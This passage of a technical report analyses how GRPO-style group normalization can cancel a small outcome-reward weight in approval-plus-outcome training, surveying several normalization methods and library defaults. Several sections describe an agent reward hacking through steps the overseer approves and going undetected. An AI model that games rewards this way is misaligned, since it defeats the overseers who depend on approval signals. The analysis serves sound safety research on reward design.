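Group normalization could explain the result. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, their rewards differ only by the flat penalty for tool use, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges that difference. Jayarao and colleagues give another explanation: when the model guesses correctly without the tool, the tool looks unnecessary, so the model uses it less, and the effect compounds. The model also began with a tool-use rate of only 1.4% on these questions, so the penalty may have kept it from learning to use the tool. They trained with GSPO, a method related to GRPO. The original version of GSPO also divides by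 the group's standard deviation, and they report no run without that division.

The remedy was to apply the cost only when at least six of a group's eight samples were correct without the tool, which restored the score to 74.5%. The cost then acts mostly in groups where correctness is nearly tied, and a very small cost was enough to reduce tool use. In an 8B model trained with a slightly stricter condition and a coefficient of 0.01, tool use on multiple-choice questions in high-resource languages was 9.8%, compared with 58.5% without the cost. However, training had no KL penalty, so even a weak incentive could have had a large effect over time.

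The recommendation study by Li, Jiang and colleagues varied the divisor for its fractional reward. When it divided by each group's spread on a 3B model without length control, the policy's KL divergence jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 updates. With one divisor for the whole batch, training kept improving. But on a 2B model with length control, dividing by each group's spread gave better results, so enlarging small differences is not always harmful.

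### What carries over to approval and outcome

No published run appears to vary a small outcome weight while step approval is flat. The case for the effect in approval-plus-outcome training therefore rests on the algebra and these reversed examples.

The cancellation should carry over, since the algebra is the same with the roles reversed. Wang's sweep supports the prediction that lowering *w* from 0.05 to 0.005 would barely weaken the outcome's influence in a flat-approval group. The WebShop runs suggest that near-ties in approval might be enough to produce the same effect. This evidence is weak, because some groups there may have tied at a perfect score and Wang did not measure how much of the spread came from the prediction reward.

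It is much less certain that the agent's behaviour would change as drastically, because outcomes are usually harder to control than predictions. Wang's agent could improve its predictions by repeating one action, but a single step in a long task often has little effect on final success, so much of the variation in outcome comes from luck or later steps. In that case, the random-reward run is the closer comparison, and it suggests slower or worse learning rather than a takeover. If the agent finds a reliable hack made of steps the overseer approves, it controls the outcome, and the comparison with the prediction reward becomes stronger.

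In ALFWorld, pursuing predictions reduced success, which created more groups where only the small terms varied. The feedback loop could run differently when the agent pursues outcomes, because this does not necessarily make approval vary less. If the agent drifts towards steps that the overseer dislikes, approval begins to vary again, which increases the spread and reduces the outcome's influence. A hack whose steps all look acceptable would not have this effect.

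The end state would also be harder to notice. Wang's collapsed agents failed every task, which would be visible in any log of success rates, whereas an agent that had learned an approved hack would have high approval and a high success rate. Once every sample used the hack, neither approval nor outcome would differ within a group, so all the advantages would be zero. Switching to mean-centering at that point would not remove the hack. The overseer would first have to recognize it, and the agent would have to try something else often enough for approval to differ within groups.

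## Experiments that switch the division off

Mean-centering alone prevented the collapse in Wang's runs without visibly hurting the main task. But dividing by the spread can speed up ordinary training, so removing the division to protect a small outcome weight may lose that benefit.

### Reward spread as a guide to step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* makes a detailed case for the division. An update follows the slope of the objective at the current parameters. Where the objective is strongly curved, the slope soon changes and a long step can overshoot. A standard rule therefore sets the step size to one divided by the maximum curvature. For a question *i* that the model answers correctly with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the paper proves that

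$$\|\nabla^2 J_i(\theta)\| \le 4X^2\, p_i(1-p_i)$$

The left side is the curvature of the success probability *J<sub>i</sub>*, and *X* is a constant that depends on the model's features. The factor *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) is the variance of a reward of 0 or 1, so questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves have low curvature and allow longer steps. A safe step needs a bound that holds along its whole length, not just at its start. That bound is proportional to the standard deviation instead of the variance. GRPO divides by the same standard deviation, which gives each question a suitable step size.

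The proof assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that each question has exactly one correct answer, and that the algorithm has access to the exact gradient and success rate of the question it draws. It also assumes that the policy is log-linear, so each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the features of different questions are orthogonal, so an update on one question doesn't affect the others.

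Under these assumptions, the paper bounds how large the gradient can still be after a given number of updates. GRPO's bound is the bound for undivided rewards multiplied by 2.5 times the average reward spread. Dividing therefore gives a smaller bound when the average spread is below 0.4, for example when every success rate is below 20% or above 80%. A smaller bound does not guarantee faster training, but the condition held in practice on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where the multiplier ended at 0.28 for easy problems and 0.45 for hard ones.

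### The same argument with a mixed reward

A mixed reward violates the first assumption, but the reasoning about curvature still applies. When approval is flat, the objective is a constant plus *w* times the success probability. Its curvature is therefore multiplied by *w*, so the algorithm can safely take steps 1/*w* times as long. By this standard, restoring the outcome reward to full size is an improvement, because the agent learns faster in that situation.

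However, "safely" means only that the step does not overshoot the optimum for that one situation. The orthogonality assumption excludes competition between situations for shared parameters, which is the designer's concern. In the earlier test-writing example, that competition allowed the division to reverse what the agent learned.

Real questions do interact in training. In the GSM8K runs, the gradients of different questions were nearly orthogonal at the start but became increasingly coupled. The curvature argument therefore gives a reason to expect the division to speed up learning, but it does not show that the division keeps approval and outcome in proportion.

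### Binary rewards leave little to reweight

The same paper compares three divisors in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K. All runs subtract each question's mean reward and use the learning rate that worked best without division. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds:

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread for each question | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
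| Spread of the whole minibatch | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

The standard deviation across seeds was 0.4 to 1.5 points. The gap appeared between updates 100 and 300, when some questions had become much easier for the model than others.

Results for a 7B model depended on the training problems. After training on harder problems, the run with group division finished about 6 points higher on AMC contest questions than the run with mean-centering, but each method had only one run. On a set of 256 problems, 68% of which the model could already solve, three seeds averaged 85.9% with group division and 86.1% without it.

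In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the divisor in a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO. They objected that the division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always answers correctly or almost always answers wrongly. The curvature argument is a defense of this same reweighting.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested Dr. GRPO and three other variants on GSM8K with a 1B model, two seeds and 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. Hou describes the differences between variants as within seed noise, which is slightly imprecise because the variants' averages span 4 points, while two seeds of the same variant differ by at most 1.8. But Dr. GRPO leads by only 0.3 and 1.8 points, and this lead may not come from removing the division by the standard deviation, since Dr. GRPO also removes the division by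 response length.

Small effects are unsurprising with binary rewards, because in groups of eight the division changes the relative weight of two questions by a factor of at most 1.5. In the earlier worked example with a mixed reward, the factor is about nine between the group with flat approval and the group with an approval spread of 0.2. A gain of a few points from mildly reweighting mathematics problems is therefore poor evidence about the division's effect on a mixed reward.

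### Noisy scores

Rewards from a learned judge can differ by tiny amounts, so their spread has no such lower limit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained an 8B model on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model that scored quality. In some runs they multiplied this score by a measure of how much a response differed from the others in its group. They then compared each reward with and without the division:

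| Reward | Win rate, divided | Win rate, undivided | Distinct answers, divided | Distinct answers, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Quality × variety of wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| Quality × variety of meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 3.35 | 5.49 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the responses. Removing the division improved every figure in the table, but the third reward did slightly worse without it on a second benchmark, ArenaHard. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that the division made little difference for mathematics problems with binary rewards.

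They explain the contrast by splitting each reward into true quality *f* and noise with variance τ², which is zero for an exact grader. The variance of a group's rewards is then roughly Var(*f*) + τ². When the responses are about equally good, most of this variance comes from noise, and the division turns meaningless differences into full-size advantages.

Step approval from a learned judge would have the same weakness. If all the steps in the earlier group of eight were equally good but the judge's scores varied randomly by 0.05, the outcome's effective weight would be 0.92, 18 times its nominal weight. Over many groups, the judge's random errors would partly cancel, but the push towards success would keep the same direction.

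An agent can also learn from a noisy outcome score. When Hou reversed 10% of the grader's verdicts at random, two GRPO runs gained 91% and 106% as much accuracy as with an exact grader. Averaging over many samples and Adam's rescaling are more plausible explanations than the division, which Hou credits in part. Hou's reason is that random reversals only shrink and shift the expected reward. But GRPO divides by the spread of the observed rewards, which the reversals do not shrink. At a success rate of 25%, the reversals lower the expected advantage gap between right and wrong answers from 2.31 to 1.75 in a large group.

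### A small term while the main term is tied

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) contains the ablation most similar to a mixed reward. Its models combine three or four numbers into an expression that equals a target. A correctly formatted answer gets a reward of 0.1, and a correct expression gets another 0.9. A weak model almost never finds a correct expression at first, so the 0.9 term stays at zero and only the format reward varies.

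Rewards of 0 and 0.1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.05, so the division enlarges the advantages about 20-fold or more. Park and colleagues give 20 as the maximum, but groups with a less even mix of the two rewards have smaller standard deviations and therefore larger factors. In the 1.5B model, responses became much longer and the reward stalled. The same happened in runs that kept only the negative advantages, but not in runs that kept only the positive ones. Park and colleagues' explanation is that large negative updates lower the probability of every token in a bad response, including the one that ends it, so the model keeps writing after it has answered.

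The 1.5B model finished with an average accuracy of 60% with the division and 85% without it. The 3B model hardly changed, with 86% with the division and 84% without it, so the harm seems to depend on how weak the model is at the start.

Dividing by the spread did not make the 1.5B model learn the format faster, since its reward rose to 0.1 at the same pace with and without the division during the first 25 steps. Mean-centering alone also did not stop the small format reward from dominating training for a while. In the main experiments, which never divide by the spread, the smaller models often learned to collect the format reward and stopped reasoning before they answered, and some runs never recovered. Park and colleagues reduced the problem by starting with larger groups, which encouraged the model to explore.

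Adam probably contributed, because there had been no earlier, larger gradients to keep its steps small. The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, was also too weak to offset the reward of 0.1. So in approval-plus-outcome training, removing the division may hardly delay the pursuit of outcomes if approval is tied almost everywhere from the beginning.

### Near the end of training

In PPO, the batch spread shrinks as the policy improves and the critic's predictions become accurate. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5B model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. They used a critic and a PPO variant with a different clipping rule.

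The advantages grew as the model approached full reward with batch normalization, but stayed small without it. Both runs reached a similar training reward, but the run without normalization did better on held-out problems from the 2025 AIME. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the same kind of noise amplification that Schaul and colleagues described, in which dividing by a shrinking spread enlarges the remaining estimation error.

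On a dataset of about 40,300 problems, removing normalization brought only modest gains, which Qi and colleagues attribute to training that had not yet converged. Their full method beat an existing critic-based recipe on 30B models, but it also bounds the critic's predictions, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of removing normalization.

An older result points to the beginning of training instead. Wijmans, Essa and Batra (2020), in *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget*, used PPO to train simulated robots to reach a given point in a building. In one configuration with a small vision network, agents scored 11 out of 100 with normalized advantages and 63 without, on a measure that combines success with path efficiency. With a larger network, the best checkpoints did not differ significantly.

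Wijmans and colleagues suspected that early advantages were tiny and that dividing by their spread caused sudden large updates. They repeated the experiment with a divisor that could not fall below 1 and used moving averages for the statistics. The small network then scored 62, but its performance still dropped temporarily later in training. Because they made both changes at once, the result supports putting a floor on the divisor but doesn't show that the floor alone was enough.

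In all these experiments, the division did the most damage where the spread was small and came mainly from something the designer did not want to emphasize. The spread came from judge noise in the diversity study, the format reward in the number puzzles, and leftover estimation error in the PPO runs. In a mixed reward with flat approval, it would come from the down-weighted outcome reward.

### The price of weak updates

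A designer who sets *w* = 0.05 has chosen the small updates that mean-centering gives in flat-approval groups. But these small updates are a disadvantage if the outcome contains useful information that the overseer lacks.

Suppose an agent chooses between two equally approved steps, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. With plain gradient ascent and the same learning rate, mean-centering takes about 42 times as many updates as group normalization to raise the success rate from 25% to 75%.

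Raising the learning rate can partly make up for removing the division. In the group with an approval spread of 0.2, the division enlarges advantages about five-fold, so a trainer who removes it can raise the learning rate five-fold and learn from approval there as quickly as before. Updates from the outcome in the flat group would then be about nine times smaller than with the division, instead of 46 times smaller. Raising the rate much further risks instability. In Hou's experiments, which kept the division, tripling the chosen learning rate brought accuracy to 47.8% at step 30, but it fell to 37.2% by step 80.

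Weak updates also waste computation. Once the overseer approves nearly every step, the samples within most groups may differ only in outcome. The trainer still has to generate all of them, but the model learns little from them.

IS-GRPO, a second algorithm from *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, could reduce this waste. It draws questions with probability proportional to their reward spread and divides by that spread. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update has the same direction as the undivided gradient, and the convergence proof no longer depends on orthogonal questions. For the two groups above, IS-GRPO would draw the flat situation about one ninth as often as the other. Averaged over these draws, a success would again count as much as 0.05 units of approval.

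The paper tested IS-GRPO only with binary rewards. On the mostly solved problems, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, one point above mean-centering, and the standard deviation across seeds was 0.6 points for both methods. A mixed reward would make the spread harder to track. The algorithm starts each question's estimated spread at 0.5 and, at each visit, moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest measurement. After 30 visits, the estimate for the flat situation would still be about twice the true value, so the outcome would count for nearly twice its intended weight. Situations in the middle of an agent's episode may never recur, so the algorithm would have no usable estimate for them.

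## Methods that normalize approval and outcome separately

A trainer can also keep the division but change what gets divided. GRPO loses *w* because it adds the rewards before dividing. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 divide each reward by its own spread before adding, or build the divisor in some other way. They were mostly designed to stop one reward from dominating the others, and only some of them also keep one reward small. None of the papers covers approval-plus-outcome training, so the figures below for that case come from applying their formulas to the earlier group of eight, with two successes and *w* = 0.05.

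### Equal shares for every reward

The simplest method is MO-GRPO, which Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MO-GRPO*. It normalizes each of the *K* rewards within the group and adds the results without weights:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{k,i} - \bar{r}_k}{\sigma_k}$$

If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, normalizing each reward separately provably gives all *K* rewards the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√*K*. Under GRPO, which normalizes the total reward, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total, so rewards that vary little have little influence.

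Giving the rewards equal influence helped in the MO-GRPO translation experiments, which rewarded accuracy and readability. Under GRPO, a 3B Llama model translating into Japanese optimized for readability so heavily that it eventually stopped using Japanese characters. A judge model preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, and preferred the MO-GRPO model's 68.8% of the time.

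With a mixed reward, however, MO-GRPO cancels the effect of *w* in every case. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying any reward by a positive factor leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, and they present this as an advantage because designers no longer have to tune scales. The nominal weight *w* is such a factor, so in the group of eight the effective weight is 2.31 for any *w*, even when the overseer has strong preferences.

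### GDPO applies the weights after the division

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, keeps the separate normalization but adds weights. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe three steps. The first normalizes each reward within the group:

$$z^a_i = \frac{a_i - \bar{a}}{\sigma_a}, \qquad z^o_i = \frac{o_i - \bar{o}}{\sigma_o}$$

A reward that is the same for every sample contributes zero. The second step adds the normalized rewards with the designer's weights, and the third normalizes the sum over the whole batch:

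$$S_i = z^a_i + w\,z^o_i, \qquad A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar{S}_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{S,\text{batch}} + \epsilon}$$

GDPO was designed to preserve distinctions that GRPO erases. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the worse answer earns neither. GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the better answer earns one reward or both. GDPO makes the advantages, before the batch step, twice as large when the better answer earns both.

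In the group of eight with tied approval, multiplying the normalized outcomes by *w* gives 0.05 × 1.73 = +0.087 for a success and −0.029 for a failure, so the outcome reward is still down-weighted after the first two steps.

The effect of the third step depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose that approval is tied in half the groups, that outcomes vary in all of them, and that approval and outcome are uncorrelated. Where approval varies, the first step gives it a spread of 1. The variance of *S* is then 0.0025 in each tied group and 1.0025 in each of the others, so the batch spread is 0.709. A success in a tied group gets an advantage of +0.12, with an effective weight of 0.16. If approval is tied in every group, the batch spread is only 0.05, and the advantage returns to +1.73.

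The next table shows how this changes as approval saturates. It assumes that approval is yes-or-no, the success rate is 25%, and approval and success are independent. The last column applies to a tied group with two successes, where GRPO gives 2.31 in every row.

| Approval rate | Groups in which approval varies | Effective weight under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.15 |
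| 99% | 8% | 0.41 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.14 |
| 100% | 0% | 2.43 |

GDPO therefore delays the outcome's return to full size but doesn't prevent it, much like batch normalization in PPO.

The last value exceeds 2.31 because outcomes are also tied in about 10% of the groups, and the zero advantages in those groups reduce the batch spread. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives the exact factor for a single reward. If that reward varies in *M* of *B* groups, GDPO's advantages are √(*B*/*M*) times GRPO's. A success in the group of eight would get +2.45 if approval were tied and only half the groups in the batch contained both a success and a failure.

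*Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that, in the idealized case, a reward's contribution to the squared advantages in the batch is proportional to the fraction of groups in which it varies. The paper uses this relation to set the weights. For a mixed reward, a rule that compensated for sparsity would raise the weight on approval as approval ties became more common. The rule could not help once approval was tied in every group, because there would be no approval signal left to weight.

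Leaving out the batch step would keep the success at +0.087 throughout training, but Liu, Dong and colleagues found that runs without it occasionally failed to converge. Setting a minimum for the batch spread might be a compromise. With a minimum of 0.5, the success could never exceed +0.17.

### Tiny approval differences become large

Unlike GRPO, GDPO changes the trade-off between approval and outcome within a group. In the earlier group with approvals of 1.0 and 0.6, one unit of approval is worth 5 before the batch step and a success is worth 0.12, so a success counts as 0.023 units of approval, about half of what the designer asked for. A success in the tied group also counts as 0.023 units of approval in this group, compared with 0.46 units under GRPO.

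In the test-writing example, the pressure against trivial tests is 2.0 where the overseer recognizes them, and the pressure toward them is 0.12 where approval is tied. Under GRPO, the two pressures were nearly equal.

The opposite error appears when approval scores are almost tied. Suppose a judge scores four steps at 0.901 and the other four at 0.900, with one success in each half. GDPO turns this 0.001 difference into an advantage gap of 2.0, the same gap it produces for scores of 1.0 and 0.6. A success adds only 0.12, so the update depends almost entirely on the tiny difference in approval. Under GRPO, that difference would produce a gap of 0.046, and a success would add 2.31.

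Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, state the general rule that, for each prompt, GDPO multiplies each reward by its weight divided by its spread on that prompt. They suspect that this wasted part of the training signal in their own runs, where a length reward varied only from 0.61 to 0.76 among acceptable answers, but they did not test this.

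In *RAGEN-2*, the lower bound on update noise is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so a tenfold smaller standard deviation raises the bound a hundredfold. GDPO would divide approval by its own standard deviation, so variation in the outcome could no longer keep the divisor large. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that outliers and ties can concentrate most of the normalized advantage on one sample. For example, if seven steps score 0.900 and one scores 0.899, the lower-scoring step gets a normalized advantage of −2.65. The paper proposes a quantile-based normalization that compresses extreme gaps.

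A consistent bias in approval would not cancel out over many groups. If a judge always scores longer steps a thousandth higher, GDPO would reward length at full strength wherever the steps are otherwise equally good. In Wang's experience, separate normalization prevented the collapse but left success on the 140-game test below the baseline, which is another reason for caution.

### What GDPO achieved in training

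Liu, Dong and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. These are averages over five runs of a 1.5B model:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Mean-centering only | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

They attribute the format failure under mean-centering to unstable training, but the difference in scale may also have contributed. The format reward has a sixth of the range of the correctness reward. When all responses in a group tie on correctness, GRPO enlarges the format term by dividing by the group's standard deviation, whereas mean-centering never enlarges it. If scale was the cause, a small reward term can remain without effect unless normalization enlarges it, though a drop to zero suggests more than slow learning.

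On math problems, the models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, the 7B model scored 53.1% with GDPO, with 0.2% of its answers over the limit, and 50.2% with GRPO, with 2.1% over. Before training, it had scored 55.4% with 86% of its answers over the limit, so both methods shortened its answers but lowered its accuracy.

Results from other groups are mixed. Hu and colleagues found that GDPO's average score on four coding benchmarks was 1.6 points higher than GRPO's for a 7B model and within 0.2 points of it for three smaller models. Olaleye and colleagues tested both methods on tool calling, and GDPO scored higher than GRPO on held-out problems with three rewards, but not with two or four. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) used GDPO's normalization for image captioning and report better results than with GRPO.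 Their rewards were continuous scores from judge models for correctness, coverage and style, which resemble step approval more closely than yes-or-no rewards do.

### Setting priorities by weight or by condition

Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested whether reward weights control the priority of each reward. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 points as the length weight fell to 0.5. It clearly rose only at 0.25, with both GRPO and GDPO.

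The GDPO paper argues that the model maximizes the length reward first, whatever its weight, because length is much easier to satisfy than correctness. In groups where every response has the same correctness score, GRPO's normalization cancels the length weight, which could produce the same insensitivity. But GDPO applies its weights after the group division, so difficulty probably matters too. A weight of 0.05 is a fifth of the smallest weight the paper tested. Still, the result suggests that a small weight on the outcome reward may not limit its influence in a mixed reward if a hack makes success easy.

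Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With this condition, GDPO's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy with the same condition, but 29.2% of its answers were too long. Changing the weight also had a steadier effect once the condition was in place.

The equivalent for a mixed reward would be to add *w·o* only to steps whose approval reaches a threshold. Success would then no longer reward steps that the overseer dislikes. But groups where an uncertain overseer gives every step a middling score would also lose the outcome reward, so a brilliant move in those groups would get no encouragement from it. And if the overseer approves every step of a hack, all of them pass the threshold, and the outcome has the same influence as before.

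### Process scores among correct answers

Outcome and step quality swap roles in PAPO, where correctness is the main reward and a judge's score for the reasoning is an addition. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, normalize correctness over the whole group, but the judge's score *q* only over the set *C* of correct answers:

$$A_i = \frac{o_i - \bar{o}}{\max(\sigma_o, \epsilon)} + \mathbb{1}[i \in C]\,\frac{q_i - \bar{q}_C}{\max(\sigma_{q,C}, \epsilon)}$$

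The second term is zero for wrong answers, so the model gets no credit for a wrong answer that the judge scores highly. It is also zero when fewer than two answers are correct. When Tan and colleagues trained a 7B model on the judge's score alone, its answers kept getting longer until its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, collapsed to 2.4%.

PAPO reached 51.3% on the same benchmark, compared with 46.3% for GRPO trained on the correctness reward alone, averaged over three seeds. Normalizing the judge's score over the whole group gave 49.6%, and multiplying the two rewards before ordinary GRPO gave 46.7%.

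The gain came largely from groups where the main reward had saturated. With correctness alone, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, while PAPO kept it near 44%. In groups where every answer is correct, the judge's score supplies the entire update at full size. Designers of mixed rewards worry about this same effect, and it clearly changed behaviour here. Among problems that both models solved, the PAPO model checked its work in 47.7% of its answers, compared with 22.7% for the GRPO model.

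In PAPO, halving the weight on the judge's term lowered performance by about 3 points but left the share of zero advantages almost unchanged. PAPO has no final batch division, so the weight still scales the judge's term when the main reward is tied. Replacing the judge's score with random numbers, normalized in the same way, gave worse results than ordinary GRPO, and they declined further late in training. This is direct evidence that amplified noise is harmful.

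PAPO would give the outcome its full effective weight of 2.31 if it were applied unchanged to a mixed reward. If the roles of approval and outcome were reversed, it would normalize approval over the group and the outcome only among approved steps, then multiply the outcome term by *w*. If the overseer approves all eight steps, a success gets +0.087 in every batch. A rejected step could not gain anything from success. This version would still enlarge small approval differences.

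### Divisors based on correlation

CorrGRPO leaves the rewards in their original units and changes only the divisor. Hu and colleagues add up the correlations ρ between all pairs of rewards in the group, counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sqrt{\sum_{l,m} \rho_{lm}} + \epsilon}$$

Here *r* is the weighted total. A reward that does not vary adds nothing to the sum, so when approval is tied, only the outcome's correlation with itself remains and the divisor is about 1. The advantages are then the same as with mean-centering, so normalization does not cancel *w*.

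If approval varies and is uncorrelated with the outcome, the divisor is √2. Positive correlation can raise it to at most 2. The scale therefore differs by no more than a factor of two between tied groups and groups where the overseer tends to approve of successful steps. Small differences in approval also stay small.

Negative correlation between approval and outcome is more dangerous. In an earlier example, the overseer gave six failures 1.00 and two successes 0.96. The correlation is exactly −1, so the four terms under the square root sum to zero. The published code adds 0.000001 to that sum, so the divisor is 0.001. The mixed rewards differ by only 0.01, but each success gets an advantage of about +7.5 and each failure about −2.5.

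This happens when the overseer marks down a hack that works. It would be common in very small groups, because the correlation between approval and outcome is always 1 or −1 for two samples that differ in both. A lower limit of 1 on the divisor would prevent the problem.

Hu and colleagues trained coding models with seven rewards, three of which had a weight of 0.05. With the 7B model, CorrGRPO averaged 51.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. It also had the highest average at the three smaller model sizes. These comparisons do not include plain mean-centering, so the benefit may come from no longer dividing by the spread of the total reward rather than from the correlations.

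Whitened advantage summation uses correlations to avoid counting the same information twice. Olaleye and colleagues normalize each reward over the batch and then apply

$$A_i = \mathrm{BN}\left(\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma^{-1/2}\, \mathbf{z}_i\right)$$

The vector **z**<sub>i</sub> holds the normalized rewards, **w** holds their weights, and Σ is a running estimate of the correlations between the rewards. Multiplying by Σ<sup>−1/2</sup>, called whitening, removes these correlations. BN is a final normalization over the batch.

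With two positively correlated rewards, whitening can reverse the smaller one. For weights *a* > *b*, they prove that this happens when the correlation exceeds

$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

With weights of 1 and 0.05, the threshold is only 0.10, so an overseer whose approval predicts success even modestly would exceed it. At a correlation of 0.3, the weight on the normalized outcome becomes −0.11, so training would penalize success when approval is equal.

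This gets worse when approval is tied across a batch, because the final normalization restores the outcome to full size. The running estimate of the correlation shrinks by only 1% per update. If the estimate were 0.3 when approval became tied in every batch, a success in a batch with 25% successes would get an advantage of −1.73 for about 110 updates and +1.73 after that.

The reversal occurred in one mathematics experiment, where the weights were 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format and the correlation was about 0.98. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. In tool calling with three rewards, whitening raised the training reward by 3.8% over GDPO in seven paired runs, but held-out accuracy was 43.8% against GDPO's 44.6%, a difference within noise. With four rewards, whitening scored about 3 points below GDPO.

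### Centering the small term only

The design that comes closest to what a mixed reward needs is the one that Peng and colleagues built for their image-cropping agent. It normalizes the main reward and only centers the small one. Their advantage for attempt *j*, with outcome *O* and price *P*, is

$$A_j = \frac{O_j - \bar{O}}{\max(\sigma_O,\, 0.15)} + (P_j - \bar{P})$$

The crop reward combines a bonus for useful crops with the 0.05 penalty for the others. Normalizing it separately from the outcome reward gave an average of 76.1% over seven benchmarks. When the two were normalized together, the model averaged 64.5%, slightly below its 65.0% before reinforcement learning, and made fewer than half as many crops on one benchmark. Training on the outcome reward alone gave 68.9%.

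The run with joint normalization also lacked the floor of 0.15. A floor of that size on the total's spread would alone have limited the enlargement to about sevenfold. The comparison therefore supports the two changes together but does not show how much the separate price term contributed.

Applied to a mixed reward without changes, this formula would normalize the outcome and give it an effective weight of 2.31. The roles have to be reversed, with approval as the main term:

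$$A_i = \frac{a_i - \bar{a}}{\max(\sigma_a,\, 0.15)} + w\,(o_i - \bar{o})$$

The effective weight is 0.05 in every group, regardless of the rest of the batch. In the near-tie between 0.901 and 0.900, the floor limits the approval gap to 0.007, so a difference in the last decimal place of the judge's score no longer dominates.

The next table compares the methods before any further normalization, except in the GDPO row that includes the batch step. The last column gives the advantage gap that the near-tie produces.

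| Method | Effective weight, approval tied | Effective weight, approval spread 0.2 | Gap from 0.001 of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.31 | 0.25 | 0.046 |
| Mean-centering only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| MO-GRPO | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.0 |
| GDPO without the batch step | 0.12 | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| GDPO, half the groups tied | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.8 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.0007 |
| Price-channel design, roles reversed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

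The reversed design keeps larger updates from approval than mean-centering alone does, but the value of a success relative to approval varies somewhat. Scores between 0 and 1 have a spread of at most 0.5, so a success counts as between 0.0075 and 0.025 units of approval, always less than the nominal 0.05. With yes-or-no approval and groups of eight, an approved step in a failed episode would always rank above a rejected step in a successful one, by at least 1.8. Peng and colleagues also ignore the price when no attempt in a group succeeds. The equivalent here would be to ignore the outcome when the overseer approves none of the steps.

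In tied groups, the reversed design gives the same advantages as mean-centering, so learning from the outcome would be just as slow and an approved hack would still receive its 0.05.

The protection also depends on what the trainer does with the finished advantages. If it normalizes them over the batch and approval is tied, the advantage of the success returns to +1.73.

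## What training code, published recipes and logs show

Most training runs take their normalization from a software library. In two widely used libraries for language models, GRPO by default adds the rewards before dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the outcome reward's weight *w* cancels whenever every response in a group gets the same approval. Standard logs do not record how often this happens.

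### Library defaults

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for GRPO in the TRL library, describes a total reward that is the weighted sum of several reward functions. The trainer subtracts the group's mean from this total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. According to Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, each reward has a weight of 1 and scaling is by group by default. Users can turn off the division with one setting. Hugging Face cautions that the size of the updates then depends on the raw scale of the rewards, but in a mixed reward, *w* needs that dependence to control how much the outcome reward affects the updates.

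verl, an open-source library that carries ByteDance's copyright, also divides by the group's spread by default, with ε = 0.000001. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* lists the same ε. At that size, ε has no noticeable effect on any weight a designer is likely to choose. Because verl computes the standard deviation with *G* − 1, the effective weight in the flat group of eight is 2.16 instead of 2.31.

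The GRPO function in verl adds up all the rewards within a response before it compares responses. If a whole episode counts as one response, the approvals of its steps are summed and every token gets the same advantage. A trainer who wants to credit steps separately has to submit each step as its own sample. However, a group with only one sample keeps its raw score as its advantage. A step with an approval of 0.2 and no alternatives from the same situation would therefore get an advantage of +0.2, and training would reinforce it even though the overseer rated it poorly.

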